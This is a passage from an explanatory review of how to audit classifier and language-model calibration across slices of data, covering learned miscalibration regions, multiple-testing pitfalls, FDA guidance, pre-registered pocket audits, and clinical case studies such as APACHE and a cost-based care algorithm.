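$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)-f(x)\tanh\bigl(\alpha|\hat\delta_\phi(x)|\bigr) & \text{if }\hat\delta_\phi(x)<0\\[4pt] f(x)+(1-f(x))\tanh\bigl(\alpha|\hat\delta_\phi(x)|\bigr) & \text{if }\hat\delta_\phi(x)\ge 0\end{cases}$$

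The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and the researchers choose α on the validation set. The formula's drawback is that it can lower a high confidence much further than it can raise it. In the two-slice example, plain addition would have corrected both slices exactly. With the formula, the α that minimises squared error lowers slice B from 0.80 to 0.68, close to its true rate of 0.70, but raises slice A only to 0.83, when its true rate is 0.90.

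Averaged over the twelve models, this correction lowered smECE in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without harming the cases in between. The global rules had uneven effects in those two kinds of region. The correction's advantage over isotonic regression in the worst slice was largest for the models whose fields varied most. This is the best evidence that the regions reflect more than a relationship between confidence and accuracy, since isotonic regression could have corrected that by itself.

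However, the comparison favours the new method because the same field defined the regions and supplied the correction. Testing both methods on groups that neither had used, such as exam subjects, would be fairer. The comparison also leaves out every other method that uses information about the input. These include multicalibration, which *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies to groups of prompts, Luo and colleagues' local recalibration, and the similarity-based calibration that *Hidden Heterogeneity* (Wagstaff and Dietterich, 2022) proposes for the same kind of problem.

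The simplest alternative is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations trained to predict whether its answer is right. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), such a probe was far better calibrated on factual questions than the confidence two families of reasoning models stated in words. A probe needs the same activations and outcomes as the field. If it did just as well here, the learned neighbourhoods would still help locate errors but wouldn't be needed to correct them.

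A later method, from Wang, Yu and Ming's *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026), combines local and global information more cautiously. It starts with a globally recalibrated probability and mixes in the frequency of each outcome among nearby cases. They explain why using a simulation with known probabilities. Where the true probability was between 0.35 and 0.65, the frequency among 50 neighbours was off by 0.097 on average, compared with 0.107 for the network's own probability. Over all cases, the neighbour frequency had the larger error, at 0.106 compared with 0.094 for the network. Local evidence was therefore useful for adjusting the network's probability but worse as a replacement for it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's approach is consistent with this because it averages signed errors and keeps the original confidence as its starting point.

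### Do the regions match human categories?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that miscalibrated regions in language and images may not match human categories. They base this on two examples, both using Qwen3-8B and both mainly visual.

The first example compares reliability diagrams on HH-RLHF, whose prompts are split into a "helpful" part and a "harmless" part. The diagrams for the two learned regions show strong errors in opposite directions, but the diagrams for the two parts don't. However, two such broad categories are a very weak baseline, and the design of the test weakens them further. The researchers randomly assigned the two responses to slots A and B, so A is the preferred response in about half the cases in both parts. The average signed error of either part can therefore show only whether the model favours slot A. The same is true of any category based on the prompt alone,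 such as cooking or medicine. A fair baseline would group cases by how the two responses differ, for example by whether A is longer.

The second example is a pair of two-dimensional maps of MMLU-Pro questions. In a map of the model's raw activations, questions on the same subject tend to lie together. In a map of the learned representation, questions separate by estimated signed error, and each region contains a mixture of subjects. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that the regions can't be reduced to broad topics, but note that questions still cluster somewhat by subject within each region.

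The maps make it unlikely that each region is simply a list of subjects, but a region with mixed subjects could still have a description that people understand. In the earlier example of two clinics and two scanners, the classifier was underconfident on scans from the machine that staff knew better. Those scans would look perfectly mixed on a map coloured by clinic or on one coloured by scanner, but anyone who looked at both attributes could name the region. The exam questions in a region might similarly share properties other than subject, such as their length, the number of options or whether they need a calculation. They might also share the letter the model chose, which is easy to check. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave summarising what the questions in a region have in common to later work.

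Li and colleagues' recalibration experiment showed that subjects matter to some extent, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's regions may supplement the differences between subjects rather than replace them.

Averaging errors over neighbours in the learned representation revealed a worst-slice gap above zero in 80% of the 48 combinations, compared with 58% for the raw activations, which follow subjects more closely. The raw version mostly found overconfidence everywhere, with little variation between inputs. This shows that training φ helps to find gaps, but it doesn't show that subject labels would have found fewer, because nobody computed the gaps for subjects. Raw activations are also a poor stand-in for subject labels, since distances between such long lists of numbers depend on many things besides the subject.

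The regions might also reflect the model's state more than the type of question. Linear probes have shown that a model's activations contain information about whether its answer is right. The network φ could use this information to group questions the model answers unreliably, regardless of subject. Such a region would help correct the model's confidence, but no description of the questions would fit it, and another model would probably have different regions.

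Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did no experiments on images, so for vision the claim rests on other work, which points the other way if anything. The regions that Perez-Lebel and colleagues found while estimating grouping loss seemed to reflect nameable properties of the pictures. Luo and colleagues compared local errors with errors in labelled groups in four experiments, two on photographs of faces and two on tables of data. Classifiers with a larger worst local error also tended to have a larger error in their worst labelled group, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.80. For ECE the correlations were between −0.20 and 0.10. Local and labelled errors therefore overlap. (The two face experiments are less reliable, because in both of them "bald" was a group as well as one of the outcomes to predict.)

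### The missing comparison

Research on error slices measures how well discovered slices match human-defined ones. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a labelled slice on which the model did badly. They then checked how many of the ten images that best represented a discovered slice belonged to the labelled one. Their method, Domino, identified the right slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures how much of each discovered slice comes from a single labelled slice. For language models, *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a search can recover human-defined slices of toxic comments.

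One way to test the claim about calibration regions is to measure how well human labels predict which region a new question falls in. An analyst could record each question's subject, length and number of options, and the letter the model chose, then train a small decision tree to predict the region from these labels. If the tree is right for nearly every new question, people can describe the region using these labels. In the scanner example, a tree that used both attributes would be right every time.

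The second is to fit three corrections to the same training questions. The first would use the confidence and the human labels, the second the confidence and the learned field, and the third all three inputs. The analyst would then compare their Brier scores on new questions. If the third did no better than the first, the field would add nothing useful to the labels. If it did clearly better, the field would contain real information absent from the labels, although a better set of labels might still capture it. MMLU would be a good place to start, because its questions already have subject labels and Llama-3.2-3B has a gap of 0.124 there. On the mapped MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3-8B's gap was only 0.066, with an interval from 0.029 to 0.102.

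Asking people to look at the regions would help too, but their descriptions would need testing. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people slices from Domino and a similar method, asked them to describe where an object detector failed, and then measured the detector's accuracy on new images that matched each description. People's descriptions were correct more often when they saw these slices than when they saw a random set of mistakes. But a description that fitted more of the images in a slice was no more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same slice differently. If someone describes an overconfident region as "questions with a negative in them", the model would need to be tested on new questions of that kind to find out whether it is overconfident on them.

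## Fixing the slices before the test data are read

Anyone who searches for miscalibrated slices and measures them on the same outcomes will probably find some, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent slices, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

If each slice has 100 cases at 80% confidence, as in the earlier example, the worst of the 20 will be off by roughly 0.09. The usual 95% interval around an error of +0.09 runs from +0.01 to +0.17, so the slice looks miscalibrated to anyone who doesn't know about the other 19. Unlike the upward bias of ECE in small samples, this bias comes only from choosing the worst slice.

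Choosing slices by their results also exaggerates real errors. Suppose a slice of 100 cases has a true signed error of +0.05, meaning the classifier is underconfident, and the analyst reports it only if the estimate is significant, which requires at least +0.078. About a quarter of samples meet that threshold, and their average estimate is +0.10. A team that raised the slice's confidence by 0.10 in response would make the classifier overconfident by 0.05.

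The simplest way to correct for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 slices, each result has to be significant at the 0.25% level, which means about 3 standard errors from zero instead of 2. For an 80% chance of detecting an error of 0.05, this raises the number of cases needed per slice from about 500 to about 950. The analyst also has to know how many slices they considered, and someone who scrolls through a model's mistakes until a pattern stands out considers many slices without counting them.

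### Star signs and aspirin

In the ISIS-2 clinical trial, more than 17,000 people who had just had a heart attack received aspirin or a placebo. Within a month, 9.4% of the aspirin group and 11.8% of the placebo group had died. To show how unreliable subgroup results can be, the researchers also divided the patients by star sign. The article *Current misconception 3* reports that among patients born under Libra or Gemini, 150 died with aspirin and 147 with the placebo, so aspirin appeared useless. Among Capricorns, it appeared to halve the death rate.

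Austin, Mamdani and colleagues (2006), in *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations*, deliberately searched the hospital records of 10.7 million adults in Ontario for chance associations between star signs and diagnoses. They randomly split the population into two halves. For each of 223 diagnoses, they found the star sign with the highest admission rate in the first half and compared it with the other eleven combined. The difference was significant at the 5% level for 72 diagnoses. Chance explains most of these, because picking the highest of twelve signs before testing raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 26%.

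Austin and colleagues then took two diagnoses for each sign and tested these 24 associations in the other half of the population. Twenty-two were no longer significant, including the largest, an 80% higher rate of lymphoid leukaemia among Scorpios. The remaining two were higher rates of gastrointestinal bleeding among Leos and of broken upper arms among Sagittarians. But 24 tests have a 71% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and neither result was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Austin and colleagues add that if they had grouped people by clinical or demographic traits, somebody could probably have thought of plausible explanations for many of the associations. Somebody could probably also explain chance results for slices such as "long questions" or "scans taken at night".

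A subgroup result can also affect treatment for decades. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 study which suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Only 179 of the 585 patients were women, too few to support that conclusion. The US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless approved aspirin for this purpose only in men, and did not include women until 1998.

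Naming a subgroup in advance reduces the risk of a false finding but doesn't eliminate it. Austin and colleagues cite PRAISE, a trial of the drug amlodipine for heart failure. The drug had no benefit in the main analysis, but it appeared to reduce deaths in one pre-specified subgroup. Chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 1,000 trials (p < 0.001). A second trial, designed to test the drug in such patients, found no effect on deaths.

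### What regulators ask for

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit when seeking permission to sell a medical device that uses AI. It recommends analyzing subgroups, generally defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and the equipment that acquired the data, such as the brand of camera. Where relevant, the subgroups should also cover the user's skill level and the device's settings.

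The agency wants companies to fix the study protocol and the statistical plan before the validation study begins, even if the study uses old records. The plan should include a method for handling multiple tests. Developers should have no access to the test data while they build the model, and they shouldn't adjust the model after seeing the test results. If a company departs from the plan, it should explain why.

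The requirements for sample size are weaker. A company that makes a specific claim about a subgroup needs enough patients in it to support the claim statistically. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients. A company might therefore test 30 patients from a subgroup, but if the classifier's confidence were 80%, the 95% interval for their signed error would extend 0.14 on either side, too wide to rule out a serious error. The agency also lists calibration plots as one of several ways to evaluate a risk score, alongside measures of how well the score separates patients who have the disease from those who don't.

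The guidance isn't binding, and the agency hasn't finished it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, similarly advises manufacturers to validate a model on representative data they didn't use to develop it. The forum says the draft is neither regulation nor guidance.

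### What a plan should fix

A plan for a slice analysis should settle every choice that could change the result and that the analyst might otherwise make after seeing it:

- The version of the classifier and the method for obtaining its confidence.
- The rule for each slice, preferably as code that assigns a case without access to its outcome.
- The measure of error. For ECE, this includes the bins and the treatment of tied scores, which produced a false gap in the audit of deepfake detectors.
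- The cases to leave out. The FDA gives the example of two skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model. The app that rejects more photographs as low quality appears more accurate, because many of the rejected photographs are difficult cases.
- The independent units, such as patients who contribute several scans each.
- The smallest error that matters, and the minimum number of cases for a test.
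- The full list of tests and the correction for their number. An analyst who tests 20 slices for overall error and again for error at high confidence has 40 tests.
- The audit sample, and who may see its outcomes before the analysis.

The last item also limits how often a team can use an audit sample. If the team recalibrates the classifier in response to a failing slice and then retests it on the same cases, the new result will probably be too favourable because those cases influenced the recalibration.

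A long list of pre-specified slices is of little use without enough data. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical AI*, examined 158 pre-specified subgroups among about 50,000 intensive-care admissions. The study compared how well two models ranked patients by risk of death, not how well they were calibrated, but it had the same shortage of data. In nine subgroups, the difference between the models was clearly larger than a preset minimum. Only one of these, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough for adequate statistical power. The subgroup with the highest score, cardiac patients aged 80 or over, was too small.

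The analyst can still include such slices if the plan states their limitations. *Prevention of haematoma progression by tranexamic acid in intracerebral haemorrhage patients* is the plan for a subgroup study within a stroke trial. The researchers chose the subgroup in advance and had a biological reason for it, but decided to treat their conclusions as exploratory because the test would probably have low power.

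### Room for discovery

A fixed plan restricts only the analysis of the audit sample, so analysts can still look elsewhere for problems they hadn't thought to list. Austin and colleagues searched half of their data without any hypothesis and kept the other half for testing. Analysts can do the same with a classifier. They can also report patterns they find in the audit sample, as long as they label these exploratory and somebody tests them on new cases. New cases are often easier to get for a classifier than for a drug, because the analyst can ask a language model more questions.

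Reserving half the cases for the search leaves a smaller test, which makes the intervals about 41% wider. Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Powerful randomization tests for subgroup analysis*, reduce the equivalent loss in clinical trials by choosing which patients are most useful for fitting a model and which for testing. They choose without looking at the treatment assignments reserved for the test, so the result remains valid.

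Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, argues that a public, time-stamped plan adds nothing if researchers justify their choices, publish their data and code, and show that other reasonable analyses lead to the same conclusion. In one example, researchers claim that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne, but report only the result for green ones, where they found an association. Anyone with the data can see that they tested 20 colours and that each test needed a stricter significance threshold.

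This works for jelly beans because the list of alternatives is short and obvious. With 18 two-valued attributes there are more than 387 million possible slices, and for text an analyst could invent an unlimited number of rules. Readers can't tell from open data how many the analyst tried.

Rubin also distinguishes between hypotheses that follow from earlier theory and evidence and those derived from the current results. An analyst might suspect that a model is unreliable in Yoruba because its training data contained little Yoruba, and that reason is just as good if the analyst thinks of it after seeing the test results. A slice justified only by a pattern in the model's mistakes lacks such support and, by Rubin's distinction, needs to be tested on new data.

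### Freezing slices that an algorithm found

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which an algorithm learns the slices and the analyst freezes their rules before reading the audit outcomes. The procedure first divides the data at random into development data (40%) for training any models that don't already exist, discovery data (30%) for learning the slices, and audit data (30%) for testing them. If the data come from several hospitals, all patients from the same hospital go into the same part.

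Modenesi and colleagues train a random forest on the discovery data, usually with 200 decision trees, to predict the outcome. Each tree sorts cases by their features into small sets called leaves, and two cases count as similar if many trees put them in the same leaf. Trees split mostly on features that help predict the outcome, so cases that differ only in irrelevant features still count as similar. The researchers link each case to the 30 or so cases most similar to it, keep only the mutual links, and divide the resulting network into clusters, which they call pockets.

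The pockets therefore depend on the outcome but not on any classifier's errors, unlike the regions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar learned, so a hospital can compare several mortality models on the same slices. This advantage would mostly disappear for language models answering questions, because the outcome is whether the model's own answer is correct, and each model would need its own pockets.

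The frozen rule sorts each new case through the same trees and assigns it to the pocket whose members it most resembles. Outcomes in the discovery data shaped the pockets, but the rule assigns a new case using only its features, not its outcome, so the pockets are valid slices. Cases that don't clearly belong to any pocket stay unassigned but still count in the overall result.

Forest similarity can obscure errors that depend on a single strong predictor, such as the number of previous illnesses. The researchers therefore build a second set of pockets by clustering cases on their features, with each feature weighted by its importance in a linear model. In the combined audit, they test both sets and allot half of the total false-alarm rate to each.

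### Slices that are too thin to test

Modenesi and colleagues test a pocket only if it has at least 100 audit cases, or 50 in their simulations with continuous outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, the pocket must also have at least 10 expected events and 10 expected non-events. If they compare two groups within a pocket, each group must meet these minimums.

The expected number of events is the sum of the classifier's probabilities. If actual events were counted instead, the choice of pockets to test would depend on the outcomes. Suppose a pocket has 250 patients, each with a predicted 5% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 12.5, so the pocket meets a minimum of ten. If only four patients die, the result is about 2.5 standard errors below the prediction, which is evidence of overconfidence. A rule that required ten actual deaths would discard the pocket because of the same low death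 count that provides this evidence.

When the data come from hospitals, the pocket must also draw on at least 15 hospitals, and no hospital may supply more than 20% of the cases. A further condition uses the effective number of hospitals:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_h n_h\right)^2}{\sum_h n_h^2}$$

Here n_h is the number of cases from hospital h. If one hospital supplies 500 cases and 20 others supply 25 each, the pocket has 21 hospitals but an effective number of 3.8, which is below the required 10. Pockets that fail any of these conditions stay in the report as "untested", and the researchers never merge them to make a test possible.

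Each tested pocket gets an interval, and all the intervals must hold at once. To set their width, the researchers simulate audits in which every true error is zero. In each of 4,999 simulations, the program gives each hospital a random weight that changes all its patients' errors together, then records the largest error in any pocket, measured in standard errors. If that figure stays below 2.8 in 95% of the simulations, for example, each interval extends 2.8 standard errors either side of its estimate. For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers use levels stricter than 95%, chosen from earlier simulations to keep false alarms at or below 5%.

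A wide interval can hide a real error, so Modenesi and colleagues also report the share of cases in pockets where they can rule out an average error of a stated size.

### Searching for planted errors

To test the method, the researchers took predictions that were exactly right and shifted them in one region of the data. They scored each method with F₁, which is 1 if it flags exactly the affected cases and 0 if it flags none of them. The combined audit did better than every alternative in 12 of the 15 scenarios with the smaller of two shifts (5 percentage points for yes-or-no outcomes). The table shows the five scenarios with yes-or-no outcomes.

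| Location of the error | Combined audit | Slices learned from the model's errors | Best other grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region defined by a risk factor | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Two regions with opposite errors | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Region in data with dependent units | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| One extreme of a factor that raises risk at both extremes | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Region defined by a feature unrelated to the outcome | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

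An overall check can't detect opposite errors. In the scenarios that included them, it raised an alarm in at most 0.7% of runs.

The combined audit did badly when the error was unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a classifier overestimates the risk of cancer on scans from one brand of scanner, but patients scanned on that brand are no more likely than others to have cancer. Splitting on the brand doesn't help trees predict cancer, so every pocket mixes scans from different machines and dilutes the error. This is a serious weakness for medical images, where differences between machines are a plausible cause of hidden errors. To look for errors both related and unrelated to the outcome, an auditor could also learn slices from the classifier's errors on the discovery data, freeze those rules too, and include them in the correction for multiple tests.

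With the larger shift, the combined audit beat every alternative in only 8 of the 15 scenarios, and in 6 it lost to at least one of them. A large error is easier to learn directly. In the scenario with two opposite errors, the slices learned from the model's errors improved from 0.22 to 0.73, while the combined audit improved only from 0.62 to 0.68.

When the researchers planted no error, the combined audit raised a false alarm in 3.1% to 5.3% of runs with independent cases. With 150 units of unequal size whose cases were correlated, the rate was 9.1% (41 of 450 runs), nearly twice the target. This is probably because something shared by all the patients in a hospital can shift a pocket's average outcome. Comparing two groups in the same pocket is less vulnerable because much of the shift cancels out. The researchers estimate that a much stricter level, about 0.25% for each set of pockets,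 would reduce false alarms to the target, but they haven't confirmed this in new simulations.

All the groupings went through the same tests, so these results compare ways of forming slices and do not show that the audit is better than published systems such as Domino. The researchers decided to combine the two sets of pockets after seeing how each performed separately. They confirmed the pattern on new simulated data for continuous outcomes, but the results in the table come from reusing earlier runs.

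### Intensive care and chest X-rays

The APACHE IVa score estimates an intensive-care patient's probability of dying in hospital. Modenesi and colleagues audited it on 20,923 stays in 40 hospitals. The signed errors below are in percentage points and come from unrounded figures.

| Pocket | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Signed error (simultaneous interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stays | 11.0% | 8.1% | −2.9 (−4.8 to −0.9) |
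| Mostly ventilated patients | 21.2% | 16.9% | −4.3 (−8.5 to −0.03) |
| Low risk | 5.4% | 2.4% | −3.0 (−4.2 to −1.9) |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | −0.2 (−2.2 to +1.7) |
| Neurological | – | – | Untested |

Earlier research had found that the score overestimates deaths. In the audit, this error is large in the low-risk pocket, which holds half of the stays, and undetectable in the moderate-risk pocket. The average predictions in these two pockets are almost the same, so lowering every score by the same rule would probably understate the risk for moderate-risk patients.

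These results are exploratory because the original protocol covered only differences between demographic groups, and the researchers added the errors by pocket after they had read the audit outcomes. The simulations had also shown too many false alarms for dependent units such as hospitals. At the stricter level of 0.25%, the overall and low-risk errors would still be significant, but the error for ventilated patients would not.

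A shortage of data limited the planned comparisons between groups. Only two pockets had enough patients to compare Black and white patients, and neither showed a significant gap. The researchers couldn't compare Hispanic and white patients because the Hispanic patients came from the equivalent of about four hospitals. In the neurological pocket, one hospital supplied more than 20% of the stays.

A shorter audit covered two public classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. After recalibration, neither had a detectable overall error. But both underestimated the probability of fluid by 23 to 28 percentage points in a pocket containing 3% of the images, and overestimated it by 5 to 8 percentage points in another pocket. In the discovery data, 95% of the images in the overestimated pocket were anteroposterior views, in which the X-rays pass through the patient from front to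 back. A person could have chosen anteroposterior views as a slice in advance, although the pocket's exact rule is more complicated.

Because the rules use only a patient's features, a hospital could identify new cases in a failing slice and send them to a doctor for review. It could also recalibrate the classifier separately for that slice, but it would have to test the change on cases it hadn't used to find the problem.

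### A badly served slice or a gap within it

If a classifier is less reliable for one group of people, the group may be concentrated in a slice where the classifier is wrong about everybody. Alternatively, the classifier may treat similar people from different groups differently. The two can look identical in a comparison of group averages:

| | Signed error in slice A | Signed error in slice B | Share of group in B | Group's signed error |
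|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concentration* | | | | |
| Group 1 | 0.00 | +0.10 | 80% | +0.08 |
| Group 2 | 0.00 | +0.10 | 20% | +0.02 |
| *Gap within slices* | | | | |
| Group 1 | +0.08 | +0.08 | 50% | +0.08 |
| Group 2 | +0.02 | +0.02 | 50% | +0.02 |

Correcting slice B for everyone removes the difference between the groups if the cause is concentration, but not if the gap lies within the slices. In that case, the developers have to find out why people with similar records have different outcomes, which may require better features or a different outcome label.

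Modenesi and colleagues found both patterns in data based on a well-known case. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex needs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that one such algorithm predicted patients' costs rather than their health, and that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They later released synthetic data generated by a program from the original records.

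The audit used 48,784 of these synthetic patient-years, 11% of them for Black patients. The researchers first converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. This interpretation was their own, and the score was not designed for that purpose. They learned the pockets from 148 features of the previous year's records, excluding race and sex, and committed to a protocol before looking at any pocket.

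The converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, and patients had an average of 1.36. But in a pocket of patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, about a third of the data, the signed error was +0.78 conditions (interval +0.68 to +0.88). In the four healthier pockets, it ranged from −0.19 to −0.72. The extreme cases were in the linear set of pockets. Among the 3% of patients with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, the score predicted 4.3 conditions and the patients had 7.7. The researchers had converted the score with isotonic regression, so these errors remained after a global recalibration.

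The signed error for Black patients was 0.65 conditions higher than for white patients, meaning that the score underestimated their illness more. Part of this gap arose because 49% of Black patients' records were in the hypertension pocket, compared with 33% of white patients'. But the gap within that pocket was 0.61 (interval 0.31 to 0.92), and two other pockets also had significant gaps. In a rough calculation that treats the four healthier pockets as one, the concentration of Black patients' records in the hypertension pocket accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.65, and gaps within pockets account for the rest. Correcting the hypertension pocket for everyone would therefore leave most of the difference.

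The researchers also trained two simple models that differed only in whether they predicted cost or number of conditions. The gap between Black and white patients was 0.47 smaller in the model that predicted conditions. No pocket in that model had a significant error or a significant gap, although a small overall gap of 0.13 remained. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which an audit by race alone would have missed. All these figures come from the synthetic data and may differ for real patients.

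### When the outcome label is biased

The audit could detect these errors only because the data included a measure of health. An audit that used costs as the outcome would have found little wrong, because the original score was approximately calibrated to costs for both Black and white patients. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so an accurate prediction of their costs understated their need for care.

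No choice of slices can solve this problem, because every slice uses the same biased label as its outcome. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors diagnose every case in one group and only two-thirds of the cases in the other. The records then show rates of 30% and 20%. A classifier that gives people in the underdiagnosed group a 20% risk will have a signed error of zero against the records, although their true risk is 10 points higher. A classifier that correctly gives them a 30% risk will have a signed error of −0.10. An analyst who trusted the records would recalibrate the correct classifier so that it underestimated their risk.

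The chest X-ray audit has the same limitation, since its labels came from radiologists' reports. If the reports miss fluid more often in one kind of patient, the audit will count the missed cases as healthy. Checking for this requires a better measure of the outcome, at least for a random sample of each slice. For X-rays, a panel of radiologists could reread the images without seeing the original report. In the care-management case, the chronic conditions served as the better measure, but they too come from medical records, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.
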